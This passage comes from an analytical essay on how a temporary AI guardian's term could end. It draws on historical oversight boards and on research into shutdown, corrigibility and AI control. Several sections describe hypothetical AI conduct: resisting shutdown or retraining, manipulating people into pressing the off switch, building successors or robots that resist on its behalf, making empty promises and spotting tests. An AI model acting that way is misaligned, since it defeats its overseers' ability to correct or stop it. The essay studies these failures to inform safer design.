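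Congress used nearly the same rule for Puerto Rico. The *Puerto Rico Oversight, Management, and Economic Stability Act* (2016), known as PROMESA, created a board of seven members whom the US president appoints and can remove only for cause. The island's governor sits on it without a vote. Under the U.S. Code's *Termination of Oversight Board*, this board also ends when it certifies that the same two conditions have been met: access to credit and four consecutive years of balanced budgets. The budgets must balance under "modified accrual" standards, which count spending when the government incurs a debt rather than when it pays the bill.

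Ten years later, the board is still in place. Its announcement *Oversight Board Certifies Fiscal Year 2027 Commonwealth Budget* (2026) says that every budget since the board began certifying them has been balanced on a cash basis, but cash balance isn't the standard for ending the board's authority. A memo from the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) calls the balanced budget of June 2025 a milestone and says that Puerto Rico needs three more. If the next three budgets are also balanced, the fourth year would end in June 2029. Auditors would then have to confirm it, and in June 2026 the latest completed accounts were for fiscal year 2022. With the same delay, they couldn't confirm the fourth balanced year until about 2033.

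It isn't clear that the board's self-interest is to blame. The late accounts are the government's responsibility, and The Bond Buyer's *Puerto Rico oversight board passes fiscal plan* reports that board members once discussed changing the law so they could disband early. The governor and legislature failed to agree on a revised budget for fiscal 2026, so the board certified one itself. According to its *FOMB Statement*, that year could still count if the audit finds it balanced. *Puerto Rico Debt and Oversight Board Explained* (Morales, 2026) reports that, by the board's account, the island's debt has fallen from over $70 billion to $37 billion.

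But the board's involvement doesn't seem to be shrinking. *A fourth branch of government?* (Díaz, 2026) describes a study that found the board was intervening more in the legislature. Over ten years, the board challenged ten laws in court and objected to more than sixty bills. In *PROMESA at 10* (Slavin, 2026), many observers said that the island's finances had improved but its political culture had not. If they are right, Puerto Rico could pass the legal test and still return to its old habits.

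Both boards were responsible for certifying when their own work was done, so who judged doesn't explain why one left after six years and the other is still in office after ten. The available evidence probably explains more of the difference. Washington had an audit within four months of the end of the year, and a board that denied the result would have looked ridiculous. Congress also made the test easier to pass in 1997, when it took over the city's unfunded pension liabilities and a larger share of its health costs. A judge with a stake in the answer does less harm if the condition is precise and other people can see whether it has been met. An AI guardian's verdict would be much harder to check, especially if the AI had gathered most of the evidence.

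Both boards also answered to a more powerful authority. In March 2026 two members of Congress introduced the *Puerto Rican People's Power Restoration Act of 2026*, which would end Puerto Rico's board under certain circumstances. Congress could pass it without the board's consent. *The Financial Oversight and Management Board may have gained stability* (Delgado, 2026) reports that the president has also tried to dismiss members, although by September a permanent block protected three of them.

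If Washington's board left too early, the mistake could also be corrected, because the law would bring back a control board if the city defaulted on a loan or missed a payroll. City officials still argue about money. WTOP News' *DC Council passes budget amid CFO dispute, funds open primaries* (2026) reports that the elected council passed a budget in June 2026 during a dispute with the chief financial officer. The mayor then declined to sign it, according to WTOP News' *Mayor cites '$837 million fiscal cliff'* (2026). This doesn't show that the board left too early, since unsupervised governments often have such arguments. But a mistake about superintelligence might leave nobody able to restore supervision.

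### How sure the judge should be

A judge will rarely be certain that humanity is ready, so they have to decide how much doubt to accept. We can use the illustrative model of term length to suggest an answer. It used invented numbers, with a 0.2% chance each year that the guardian goes wrong (g), a 2% chance each year that an unready humanity becomes ready (L), and a 50% chance of catastrophe if the guardian leaves too early (H).

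Waiting one more year helps if humanity becomes ready during that year and would have suffered a catastrophe without the delay. It hurts if the guardian goes wrong during that year and releasing humanity now would have turned out well. When humanity is 82% likely to be ready, each of these has a probability of about 0.18%, so the judge should release it at that point, which comes in year 85. (In general, the judge should act once the chance that humanity is unready falls to g/(H(L + g)).)

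Suppose several judges agree about everything except how safe the guardian is. The last column gives the total risk that each judge's date carries if the true figure for the guardian is 0.2%.

| Judge's estimate of the yearly chance that the guardian goes wrong | Readiness the judge waits for | Date | Real total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 33% | Year 20 | 36% |
| 0.2% | 82% | Year 85 | 23% |
| 0.05% | 95% | Year 151 | 28% |
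| 0.02% | 98% | Year 196 | 33% |

The last judge thinks the guardian is ten times safer than it is and keeps it for an extra 111 years. This judge believes the total risk is about 5%, when it is really 33%. Overconfidence in the guardian is the only cause of the delay, since the judge is honest, has no stake in the result and estimates humanity's readiness correctly throughout.

Exaggerating the danger of leaving too early has a smaller effect. A judge who was certain it would mean catastrophe would wait for 91%, in year 120. So if a judge keeps refusing to end the guardianship, the first question is how safe the judge thinks the guardian is.

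Experience wouldn't correct this mistake quickly. A guardian with a 0.2% chance of going wrong each year has an 85% chance of behaving well for eighty years, and one that is ten times safer has a 98% chance. Someone who started out thinking they were equally likely to have either guardian should, after eighty good years, think there is a 54% chance that they have the safer one. Most people would probably be much more confident than that. The guardian might make the same mistake about itself, since a subtle flaw in its values could look to it like good judgment.

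The threshold assumes that the judge learns nothing by waiting except that time has passed. If someone is about to run a decisive test, the judge should normally wait for the result. At 82% readiness, another year under the guardian means a loss of about 0.2 percentage points, while immediate release carries a 9% chance of a catastrophe that the test might avert.

### The people under the guardian

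Besides having a right to decide, people might judge quite well as a group. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet showed that a majority can be much more reliable than its individual members. If each of 101 voters has a 60% chance of being right and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 98% of the time.

The difficult part is ensuring that voters judge independently. After forty years of guardianship, nearly everything voters knew about dangerous projects might come from the guardian. If a single misleading report convinces most of them, adding more voters doesn't correct the error. People could also get used to the guardian and approve each extension without thinking, as presidents have done when renewing states of emergency.

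The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a way to counter this habit in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), which deals with the aftermath of terrorist attacks. The executive could declare an emergency and act alone for a week or two. A simple majority of the legislature could then extend the emergency for about two months. The next extension would need 60%, the one after 70%, and every later one 80%. South Africa's constitution has a milder version, in which the first extension needs a majority and later ones need 60%.

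At the end of Ackerman's scale, just over a fifth of the legislature can stop an emergency. The American system is almost the reverse, because a president can veto an attempt to end an emergency and needs just over a third of one house to uphold the veto. Under Ackerman's rule, an emergency can last a long time only if the government keeps persuading its opponents that the emergency is real.

For a guardian, the intervals between votes would have to be years. Suppose it needed a majority to stay in power in year 10, 60% in year 20, 70% in year 30 and 80% in each decade after that. If people trusted the guardian more each decade out of habit, the rising threshold would help offset that. But the 80% rule would begin in year 40, when there is still a 45% chance that humanity is unready, according to the illustrative model. A fifth of the governments could then remove the guardian, and those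 with secret AI projects would have the strongest reason to vote against it.

Ackerman designed his rule for emergencies that normally end, but the knowledge of how to build a superintelligence will probably last. A required majority that rose more slowly and stopped at 65% or 70% would fit that danger better. The guardian's supporters would still have to win over some doubters, which a simple majority never requires.

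### Courts, international bodies and other AIs

A third party can have less of a stake than the guardian and more expertise than most voters. A standing court could hire specialists, question witnesses and publish its reasons. Its main weakness is that it depends on others to bring cases and on the guardian for much of the evidence. This dependence can matter a great deal, as legal guardianship shows.

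In the United States, a court can appoint a guardian to make some or all of an adult's decisions, for example after a brain injury. An estimated 1.3 million adults have guardians. Every state has a process for restoring their rights, but the National Council on Disability (2018), a federal agency, found that people rarely use it. *Guardianship Termination and Restoration of Rights* (Wood and Pogach, 2018) cites a study that found only 275 terminations in four states over three years. In Virginia, according to the Center for American Progress, ten people regained their rights between 2015 and 2021, while courts granted more than 4,000 new guardianships.

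These figures don't show how many people should have regained their rights. Many people under guardianship have dementia or other conditions that don't improve, and nobody has reliable national data. But some people clearly recover and then find it hard to end the guardianship. KFF Health News' *A Catch-22 Trips Up Some in Legal Guardianship* describes Nicholas Clouse of Indiana, who had a brain injury in a car crash at 18. His mother and stepfather became his guardians and said it would be temporary. Years later he was a welder with a wife and daughter who wanted to make his own decisions. He needed a lawyer to petition the court, but his parents controlled the money he would have used to hire one. He eventually found a free lawyer and filed a petition in January 2021. His parents insisted on a psychological evaluation, which found the guardianship unnecessary, and they agreed to end it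 that August.

Even a perfectly impartial court couldn't have helped Clouse until he reached it. An AI guardian might likewise control the computers, data or communications that humans would need to make their case. A court that could end the AI's authority would need its own funds and investigators, and regular hearings whether or not anyone asked for them. Diller, in *Courts must revamp approach to guardianship, a potent legal tool*, recommends limited terms or periodic reviews for human guardianships too.

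The outcome also depends on who bears the burden of proof, which tends to fall on the person under guardianship. Wood and Pogach count seven states that require proof that the guardianship should more likely than not end, and eight that require stricter "clear and convincing" evidence. A model law that two states follow shifts the burden. Once the person makes an initial case, whoever opposes ending the guardianship must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it is still justified.

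Suppose that "clear and convincing" means 75% (courts don't give a figure). In the illustrative model, if humans had to prove that they were ready, the guardian would leave in year 69. If the guardian had to prove that they were unready, it would leave in year 14, as soon as readiness passed 25%. With a guardian as safe as the model assumes, the risk is 24% if the burden is on humans and 39% if it is on the guardian. With a guardian that has a 1% chance each year of going wrong, the risks are 56% and 46%. The burden should fall on the guardian only if a wrongful guardianship is the bigger danger, though Clouse's case may seem to support putting it there every time.

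An international body could review the guardian much as a court could, though its members might vote according to their governments' interests. Other AIs might be better at checking the guardian's claims, but they could share its flaws if developers had trained them similarly, and an AI capable of judging the guardian might also aim to replace it. A debate could make use of this rivalry. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed that two AIs argue against each other while a human judges, on the theory that it is easier to expose a lie than to defend one. The guardian could argue for staying and a rival AI for ending its term, though this would work best if the human judge could follow the argument.

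### Rost's argument that the checks fail together

Rost doubts that humans could follow it. His paper of April 2026 considers what he calls a bounded superintelligent authority, which is close to a guardian with a renewable term. It has five defining conditions:

1. An AI with abilities substantially beyond those of any human or human institution holds a defined role in a system with several levels of government.
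2. A constitution limits it to a specified domain, such as monitoring threats to humanity's survival or checking that states obey a treaty.
3. National, regional and local institutions keep full authority over everything else.
4. Human institutions can constrain, suspend, replace or dissolve the role.
5. The arrangement needs reauthorisation at regular intervals.

Rost also assumes that the AI at least tries to carry out its mandate, so the problems he finds would arise even if its developers had mostly succeeded.

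In existing institutions, one safeguard can make up for the weakness of another. A central bank may explain its reasoning badly, but legislators can still see whether inflation is on target, question the bank's leaders and eventually replace them. Rost argues that this stops working when overseers can no longer evaluate the institution. The view of legitimacy he uses requires citizens to be able to follow the reasons for the power over them. Accountability requires overseers to assess the AI's performance, and protection from domination requires them to contest its decisions. All three depend on people being able to evaluate the AI, so if people lose that ability, all three fail. The reauthorisation vote could still take place every ten years, but nobody would have a good basis for voting either way.

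The risk depends heavily on whether the safeguards fail independently. Suppose each of three safeguards would miss a bad guardian one time in five. All three will miss it less than 1% of the time if they fail independently, but 20% of the time if they always fail together.

An obvious objection is that Rost guaranteed his result by taking his tests from democratic theory, which expects people to understand those who govern them, and applying them to an AI he defined as far beyond human abilities. Rost replies that his framework gives varied results for existing institutions, whereas a rigged one would have failed them all. Sentencing software partly fails on legitimacy, central banks largely pass on accountability, and emergency powers run into trouble when someone has to end them. He also argues that the framework's democratic commitments should be explicit, so that people can ask whether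 each failure shows a problem with the AI or with the theory.

The first answer isn't very convincing, because a framework can distinguish between human institutions and still allow only one verdict on a superintelligence. The second answer is better. It concedes a good part of the charge, but the finding that several apparently separate safeguards depend on a single ability is useful even to someone who rejects the democratic theory.

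Rost's conclusion also depends on how hard the guardian is to understand. If its reasoning is merely opaque, better tools might reveal it. If humans couldn't follow the reasoning even with those tools, the problem is permanent, and he suggests restricting such an AI to areas where people can at least judge the outcomes.

Overseers who can't evaluate the guardian might still be able to judge human readiness in part, by watching a human agency at work and seeing how many hidden projects it finds. But to know how much readiness is enough, they also need to estimate how likely the guardian is to go wrong, which they can't do. A court might correctly conclude that humanity was 90% likely to be ready and still not know whether to end the guardianship now or wait another fifty years.

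### A mechanical test

With a mechanical test, nobody has to judge at the moment of decision whether humans are ready. For example, the treaty could end the guardian's authority automatically once a human agency had found 59 out of 59 hidden projects. Nobody could use bribery or persistent pressure to change how the test is applied, and the standard would be the same in year 90 as in year 10. People would still have to judge what counts as ready, but they could do so before they had come to depend on the guardian.

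But an accurate number can still be a poor measure of what it is supposed to track. Washington's accounts showed surpluses in 1991, 1992 and 1993, just before its financial collapse. Mihm explains that the 1991 surplus came from selling $331 million of bonds to cover an old deficit, and that the 1993 surplus included $173 million gained by counting fifteen months of property tax in a twelve-month year. A law that ended supervision after three balanced years would have released the city after 1993, even though it ran a deficit of $335 million the next year.

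An agency that wanted to be rid of the guardian could do something similar by practising only the kinds of exercise in the test. It could also keep retaking the test until it passed. An agency that finds 95% of hidden projects has about a 5% chance of finding 59 out of 59. If it takes the test every year for twenty years, it has a 63% chance of passing at least once. Requiring two passes in a row would reduce this to about 4%, which is a good argument for Washington's rule of four consecutive years.

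Better tests would fix some of these problems, but the people who write them can't foresee every danger that might exist in sixty years. It would be safer to use a mechanical test to shift the burden of proof. Before the agency passes, a simple majority could renew the guardian's term. After it passes two years running, the guardian's authority would lapse unless 65% voted to keep it. If the test had missed something important, critics of the test could say so, but they would have to convince people who had just watched the agency succeed.

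## Whether the guardian would stand down

The guardian could refuse to step down, even after a judge rules that humanity is ready or a fixed term ends, for at least three reasons. A power-seeking guardian has goals its builders never intended, and it wants to keep its power to pursue them. A literal guardian has exactly the goal its builders wrote down, such as preventing catastrophes from forbidden AI, and concludes that stepping down would defeat that goal. A worried guardian cares about people much as its builders hoped and sincerely believes that humanity isn't ready.

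All three guardians might say "not yet" when asked to stand down, but different things would change their minds. Better evidence of human readiness could persuade the worried guardian but might never persuade the literal one. If the yearly chance of catastrophe is 0.1% under a well-run human agency and 0.01% under the guardian, staying is better by the literal guardian's measure in every future year, even if everyone else thinks 0.1% is acceptable. The power-seeking guardian would raise whatever objection would keep it in power.

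It would therefore help to ask the guardian in year 5 which test results would satisfy it in year 30. An honest literal guardian would reply that none would, which would give people 25 years' warning. A worried guardian would name some results, and people could later hold it to them. A power-seeking guardian could name an easy target and then find an excuse to ignore it, but the excuse would also warn people, though possibly late.

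The worried guardian is the most awkward of the three because it may be right. If people are unready, its refusal to stand down could save billions of lives. But a guardian that stays whenever it is sure people are making a mistake will also stay when it is sure but wrong, and nobody else may be able to tell whether it is right. Builders who want the guardianship to end reliably need a guardian that leaves even when it disagrees, and they have to accept that it may sometimes leave too early.

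Most of the relevant research is about switching an AI off. Thornley (2024) describes the shutdown problem as designing an AI that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Standing down is a bit different, because a retired guardian might stay switched on to answer questions, and one that is switched off hasn't really stood down if its robots are still carrying out its last orders. But an AI that resisted being switched off would probably also resist giving up power at the end of its term.

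### Why most goals favour staying

The standard argument that an AI would resist comes from the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro, who made it in 2008. It doesn't assume that the AI fears death or enjoys power:

1. For most goals, an AI can achieve more if it keeps running than if it stops.
2. A capable AI will recognise this.
3. So it has a reason to prevent anyone from stopping it, whatever its goal is.

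*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) applies the same reasoning to an AI's goals. An AI that wants one thing will usually get less of it if its programmers make it want something else, so it has a reason to resist the change. This holds even if the AI knows that the programmers gave it the wrong goal by mistake.

Goertzel replied that Omohundro's arguments are "mainly evolutionary". He wrote that they apply to an AI that has to compete for survival against others of roughly equal intelligence and power, and that the AI Nanny would have no such rivals unless someone secretly got past its defences or aliens arrived.

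This reply doesn't answer the argument above, which doesn't depend on competition. The problem arises if some people want to switch the Nanny off, even if it has no equal. If anything, having no rivals would make it easier for the Nanny to resist. Goertzel also wanted its goals to include staying smarter and more powerful than any human for the full 200 years, so it would have a reason to hold on to its power even without Omohundro's argument. The reply works better against the related worry that the Nanny would grab ever more resources, since an AI with no competitors needs them less.

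Goertzel's second answer is that power corrupts humans because of human psychology, and an AI built to pursue certain goals has no reason to swap them for greedier ones. That seems right, and Soares and colleagues would agree that an AI tends to keep its goals. This stability is the best protection the builders could have if they correctly specified how the guardian's rule should end. But the AI will also keep badly written goals, so if the builders made an error, the guardian may defend that error for 200 years.

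In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad says the standard argument proves less than people suppose, because an AI may have many goals at once. Survival may help with one goal but conflict with another, such as respecting what people want, and the argument doesn't show which goal the AI would act on. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a similar objection to a mathematical version by Alexander Turner and colleagues, who proved that for most ways of rearranging an AI's values, the best strategy avoids shutdown. We can't infer much from that result about what an AI will do with the values it has.

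These are good objections to the claim that AIs in general will resist. They apply less to a guardian, because its builders wouldn't choose its values at random. They would give it a goal that it can serve only while it has power, and they would want it to take that goal extremely seriously. Something else in its design has to outweigh the incentive this creates to keep power, and researchers have suggested several candidates.

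### Making the guardian indifferent

*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) starts with a person in a room with a finger on a detonator, ready to blow up an AI if it misbehaves. The AI's obvious response is to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong proposes making the AI value being blown up and surviving equally, so that it has nothing to gain by interfering.

The method adjusts the AI's score in every future where the explosives go off. It subtracts the average score the AI would expect if they went off and adds the average score it would expect if they didn't, which makes the two averages equal. Its main attraction is that nobody needs to understand the AI's goals to use it, so it could work on a power-seeking guardian as well as a worried one.

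Soares and colleagues show why the score the AI gets for shutting down has to be exactly right. In a simplified version of their model, with invented numbers, the AI scores 100 if it keeps running, and there is a 50% chance that someone presses the shutdown button. The AI can leave that chance unchanged, or give up 5 points of its running score to change it to 10% or 90%.

| Score for shutting down | Leaves the button alone | Makes pressing less likely | Makes pressing more likely |
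|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 70 | 89.5 | 45.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 95.5 | 99.5 |
| 160 | 130 | 101.5 | 153.5 |

An AI that gets too little reward for shutting down will try to keep people from pressing its shutdown button. If the reward is too large, the AI will try to get the button pressed. Soares and colleagues warn that if it couldn't reach the button itself, it might deliberately do something harmful so that its programmers would press it.

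Some philosophers would accept that risk. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose giving an AI the goal of being shut down, partly because an AI that escaped human control would then switch itself off rather than hurt anyone. They argue that the danger of it manipulating people into shutting it down isn't so serious. The danger looks more serious for a guardian, which has to serve for decades. A guardian with this goal would have a strong reason to convince the judge in year 2 that humanity was ready.

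Even a perfectly balanced guardian might prepare badly for its own shutdown. Thornley (2025) notes in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* that Armstrong's AI behaves as if it were certain that nobody will shut it down. It therefore has no reason to keep its off switch working, and it will make long-term investments even if it is about to stop. Such a guardian wouldn't sabotage the handover, but it might neglect the equipment needed for it and start a fifty-year project in the last week of its term.

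Indifference also works badly with a fixed term, because a guardian with a fixed end date knows in advance that the shutdown will happen. The adjustment compares a future with the shutdown to one without it, and if the AI learned in advance that one outcome was impossible, the calculation could end up dividing zero by zero. Armstrong preferred a truly random trigger, such as a quantum measurement, for this reason.

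Armstrong expected an AI that improved itself to keep the adjustment, but he couldn't guarantee it. He warned that the AI might also undermine the purpose in other ways, for example by placing more value on defection in situations the adjustment didn't cover. He also described what the AI should value without giving a way to train an AI to value it, and developers in 2026 train their systems and can't just write in a formula. Soares and colleagues tried several variations and found none that met all their requirements. One requirement was that the AI should build other AIs only if those also obey shutdown commands.

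### Leaving it unsure what people want

Another approach is to make the guardian want whatever people want, while leaving it unsure what that is. An order to stop is then evidence of what they want. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analysed this in 2017 as the off-switch game, in which an AI chooses between acting on its own judgment, switching itself off, and letting a human decide.

Suppose the guardian thinks there is a 60% chance that staying would be good for people, worth +10, and a 40% chance that it would be bad, worth −8. Switching off is worth 0. If the guardian stays without asking, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = 2.8. If it defers to a human who always judges correctly, it stays only when that would be good, so the expected value rises to 0.6 × 10 = 6. Deferring is better here because the human knows whether staying would be good, and the guardian is unsure.

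Suppose the human gets it wrong with probability e, in either direction. The guardian then misses some of the good cases and allows some of the bad ones, so deferring is worth 6 × (1 − e) − 3.2 × e, or 6 − 9.2e. This is more than 2.8 only if e is below about 35%. If the guardian thinks people are wrong more often than that, it will ignore them because it expects them to be better off that way.

This suggests that a guardian may not stand down if people installed it because they judge such dangers badly. Its makers would have given it a high estimate of e from the start. People may still be good judges of when it should leave, but the guardian would have to believe this, and it might not after watching them fail their readiness exercises for forty years.

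The limit also tightens as the guardian becomes surer of itself:

| Guardian's confidence that staying is good | Highest human error rate at which it defers |
|---|---|
| 50% | 44% |
| 60% | 35% |
| 90% | 8% |
| 99% | 0.8% |

A guardian learns about people throughout its term, so it will tend to be most confident at the end, when its obedience matters most. If it cooperates only because it is uncertain, it could be very cooperative in year 1 and stubborn by year 100.

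Soares and colleagues raise the more basic objection that the AI has to be uncertain about the right thing. They imagine programmers who tell an AI to maximise everyone's inner satisfaction and expect to correct it by telling it when they are dissatisfied. The AI might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and eager to find out, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people by switching it off.

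Thorstad is more hopeful. He thinks a human request to stop is strong evidence that carrying on could be disastrous, especially if people can express how worried they are. He also thinks an AI that cares about human wishes will not want to defy them. He compares it to his dog, which doesn't always do what he wants but will not eat him, and which drops something disgusting it wants to eat off the pavement when he tells it to.

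The comparison works best when the AI expects the human to know better. In the example above, the guardian starts out 60% confident that staying is good. An order to leave from someone who is wrong 20% of the time should lower that confidence to 27%, and the guardian would leave. If the person is wrong 40% of the time, the order should lower it only to 50%, and the guardian would stay. A worried guardian could therefore update its beliefs correctly and still refuse the order.

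*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that an AI may avoid shutdown even when the human makes no errors of reasoning and both want exactly the same thing, if each sees only part of the situation. Measures that ought to help can sometimes make the problem worse. A guardian and the people overseeing it would nearly always have this gap in information, because the guardian would know about dangers that people had never seen.

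### Removing the preference for a longer life

Thornley's proposal tries to avoid relying on the exact balance that indifference needs or on what the AI thinks of human judgment. He defines "preference" by behaviour. An AI prefers one option to another if it always chooses the first, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

If an AI is exactly indifferent between stopping today and running for another year, a slight improvement to that year will make it prefer to keep running. But some ways of lacking a preference survive small improvements to one option. In Thornley's example, you might have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still have none between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, even though you prefer mint with chips to plain mint.

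Thornley would train an AI to treat lives of different lengths in this way. It would prefer one possible future to another only if it shut down at the same time in both. He proves that, with some further conditions, such an AI would never give up anything to change when it shuts down. Resisting shutdown nearly always means giving up something, if only time and computing power, so it wouldn't resist. It would act roughly as you might if you were certain that nothing you did could change your chance of dying at any given moment.

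This has two advantages for a guardian. It doesn't depend on the guardian's other goals, so Thornley can use an AI that cares only about paperclips as his example. It also needn't leave the guardian defenceless, because Thornley defines shutdown as receiving a particular signal, and the AI can still make an effort to avoid being hit by a car. A guardian could likewise defend itself against a rogue state's missiles and still obey the authorised signal, though the safety of this arrangement would depend on who could send that signal.

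The obvious drawback is recklessness. Thornley describes an AI that can earn its user $1 honestly or steal $2. If it steals, there is a 99% chance that someone shuts it down before it can earn a further $100, compared with 1% if it works honestly. It steals because, however long it runs before shutdown, stealing brings in a dollar more. A guardian like this would accept dismissal calmly, but for the same reason the threat of dismissal wouldn't deter it from anything. Thornley replies that people can shut the AI down and retrain it to care about not stealing. That is a good answer for theft, but a much worse one if the guardian recklessly starts a war.

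Thorstad objects that the design wastes the AI's ability. In a small grid where an AI collects coins, an ordinary AI will press a button to get more time if there are enough coins to collect. Thornley's AI presses it only about half the time, however many coins there are. That is a serious flaw in most products, but it is close to what the builders of a temporary guardian want, since they don't want the guardian to extend its own term just because there is still good work to do.

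The more important gaps concern what the AI does in advance. Thornley gives a case in which a coin toss decides whether the AI could earn $3 or nothing in its final period. If the toss goes well, people will probably shut the AI down before it can earn the $3. Before the toss, the AI can build a robot that will resist shutdown on its behalf in that case. Among the futures in which the AI reaches the final period, the robot raises the share in which it earns the $3 from 17% to 44%. So the AI builds the robot, although it would never resist shutdown after seeing the result of the toss. Thornley thinks this will rarely matter, because the AI must be able to bind itself in advance and doing so uses resources. A guardian with factories and decades to plan could probably bind itself this way and would probably have the resources to do it.

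Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards shutdownable agents*, tested the training method on two small language models. The method gives an AI less reward for repeatedly choosing to run for the same length of time before shutdown. The AI can't see or remember its earlier choices, so it earns the most reward by choosing at random. The researchers also offered the models new kinds of choice in which they could pay to delay shutdown. Training reduced the average probability of paying from 62% to 30% in one model and from 42% to 23% in the other. Paying was the most likely choice on more than half the questions before training, and on about 1% or fewer afterwards.

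These results are encouraging for a method that requires few resources, and the models remained good at the task. But 23% is still far from zero, and the questions were about points in a game. One participant in a discussion of the work also concedes that the design gives no guarantee about any other AIs the first one builds. Exact copies would share its neutrality, and the first AI wouldn't go to any trouble to hide what it was building, so people might notice in time.

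*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines these ideas and treats shutdown as part of a game in which a human sends an AI both preferences and a shutdown instruction. Non-Archimedean utilities allow one thing to matter so much that no amount of another can make up for it. If obeying the instruction had that kind of priority, a guardian wouldn't weigh it against the lives it expected to save by staying in power. But its builders would need to be very sure that nobody could forge the instruction.

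### Goals that expire

A simpler idea is to write the end date into the goal. The guardian would count only the catastrophes it prevented before the end of year 30. Even a guardian that took its goal literally would then have no reason to try to stay in power after that.

It would have no reason to leave, either. On the first day of year 31, its goal would give it no reason to prefer handing over the missiles to keeping them or letting them rust, so the goal would also have to include completing the handover by the last day of year 30.

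The guardian's actions in year 29 could be worse. Suppose it could slightly reduce that year's risk by taking the computers that the human agency trains on, or by running its interception systems so hard that they would fail in year 31. By its own measure, both would be pure gain, because it would have no reason to preserve what humans would need after its term ended.

The guardian might also build a successor with no end date. For example, a guardian with a 30-year term might create a helper in year 12 to run its interception network. Giving the helper an end date would take some effort and wouldn't prevent any catastrophes before year 30, so the guardian might leave it out. The guardian would then stop on time, but the helper would keep running indefinitely. This could happen even if the guardian wasn't trying to keep power, as long as it was indifferent to what happened after its term.

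The builders could require every successor to have the same end date, but they would have to define "successor". A copy of the guardian would clearly count. It is less clear whether the definition should include a factory that keeps producing patrol robots or a law that the guardian persuaded forty parliaments to pass.

They could instead make the guardian care about how things go after year 30. It would then look after the agency's computers, but it would again have a reason to stay, because staying is one way to make things go well. A possible compromise is to score it on a last-day inspection of the state of the equipment, the skill of the human staff and a register of every system it had built. That goal would end on time, but the guardian would be trying to pass the inspection, which may not be the same as leaving things in good order.

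### Accepting limits it could overcome

All these designs are meant to produce an AI that could keep its power but gives it up. Rost calls this the most important and most paradoxical requirement for a superintelligence in public office. He sees three ways it might be met and finds a problem with each.

A guardian might stand down because it values accepting limits. Rost objects that this only restates the alignment problem, since people would have to know how to give an AI that value and how to check that they had succeeded. Thornley's work is a partial answer because it aims for something much simpler than good values, an AI with no preference about its lifespan. That may be easier to train than a full understanding of what humans want, so builders might still get the guardian to stand down even if they got other things wrong.

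Alternatively, the system's architecture might prevent the AI from getting round the limits, however clever it was. Rost notes that nobody has demonstrated this at the relevant level of ability. Soares and colleagues also think it is the wrong aim. They compare it to fixing a toaster design that burns the bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. An AI whose goals favour resisting will keep looking for ways around the limits, and its builders have to think of every one before it does.

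Or the AI might not be capable enough to escape. Rost says this contradicts the assumption that it is a superintelligence. That objection is weaker for a guardian, which has to be stronger than any secret project but not necessarily stronger than all of humanity acting together. It might depend on human workers for electricity and spare parts, for example. But if people could disable a guardian by withholding spare parts, a hostile government could too, and a capable guardian would probably notice the dependence and try to reduce it.

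Rost adds a possible fourth route, in which the AI works out for itself that it should accept correction because it can govern well only if people trust it. He isn't sure whether this differs from valuing limits in the first place. This route is also weakest when the guardian is due to stand down, because a guardian that keeps its promises only to be trusted in future has the least reason to keep them on its last day. This might not apply if other AIs were waiting to take office and the guardian cared whether people would trust them.

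### Evidence from present systems

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, calls for extreme caution about giving AIs high-stakes power that people can't take back, and for avoiding that step for now where possible. It also asks the models not to undermine people's ability to correct them or shut them down. A temporary guardian is an awkward case under this policy, because its power is supposed to be revocable, but nobody would know for certain whether it was until they tried to revoke it. Training may also fail to produce the behavior that a company's published principles describe.

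Models' behaviour is better evidence of whether a guardian would stand down than their makers' intentions are. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) found that seven current models usually stopped when told to, but none did so in every situation. When the models had no way to check who had sent a request, some of those that most reliably obeyed genuine requests were also the easiest to stop with a fake one. If a guardian had this weakness, the people it was meant to restrain could dismiss it with a forged message.

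A model's promise to give up power is weak evidence that it would do so, mainly because a misaligned model has every reason to promise the same. Most models would probably say yes if asked. Suppose people think a guardian is 80% likely to be aligned, and that 95% of aligned guardians and 90% of misaligned ones would promise to leave. Hearing the promise should raise their confidence only to 81%. A model has also learned from text what a trustworthy AI is supposed to say, so its promise may reveal more about that text than about what it would do. It also makes the promise before it has any power to lose.

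Tests of behaviour have a similar weakness if the model knows it is being tested. Biyani and colleagues found that tests built from recordings of real developers at work were harder to recognise than tests built from standard benchmarks, so researchers can reduce the problem. Eliminating it would be hard for a guardian, because people can't secretly stage the end of a thirty-year world guardianship for an AI that can see the whole world.

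Thorstad would say that this worry is exaggerated, because AIs learn general lessons. He criticises a mathematical model by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, who assume that training settles how an AI behaves in situations it has met and leaves everything else open. On that assumption, an AI that had learned not to steal garden snakes might still steal an albino one, which Thorstad finds absurd. He is probably right about the snakes, since a snake's colour has nothing to do with whether stealing is wrong. But in a real handover, unlike a practice one, the guardian actually loses its power, and a power-seeking guardian would care about that difference more than any other.

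Even a long record of obedience is limited evidence that a guardian would give up all its power. If it gave up some small power a hundred times without resisting, people could be 95% confident that it would resist fewer than 3% of such requests. They could not apply that figure to a request to give up everything unless they had some reason to think the guardian would treat it like the others.

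## Whether people who depend on a guardian could do its work

Even if a guardian stands down when told to, the people it leaves in charge may be unable to do its job. Humans have done only part of that job before, so the usual description of the handover as humans taking power back is only partly accurate. Governments inspected weapons sites, tracked epidemics and investigated conspiracies long before anyone proposed a guardian, and they could do so again. But no human institution has ever policed rival superintelligences, so whoever takes over that work will have no experienced people to consult.

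An agency that kept every skill humans had when the guardian started might still be unable to do the guardian's job by the time it steps down, because the job may have grown to include new work. The main danger with the older work is that people forget how to do it, but they would have to learn the new work while the guardian is doing it for them.

### Four kinds of dependence

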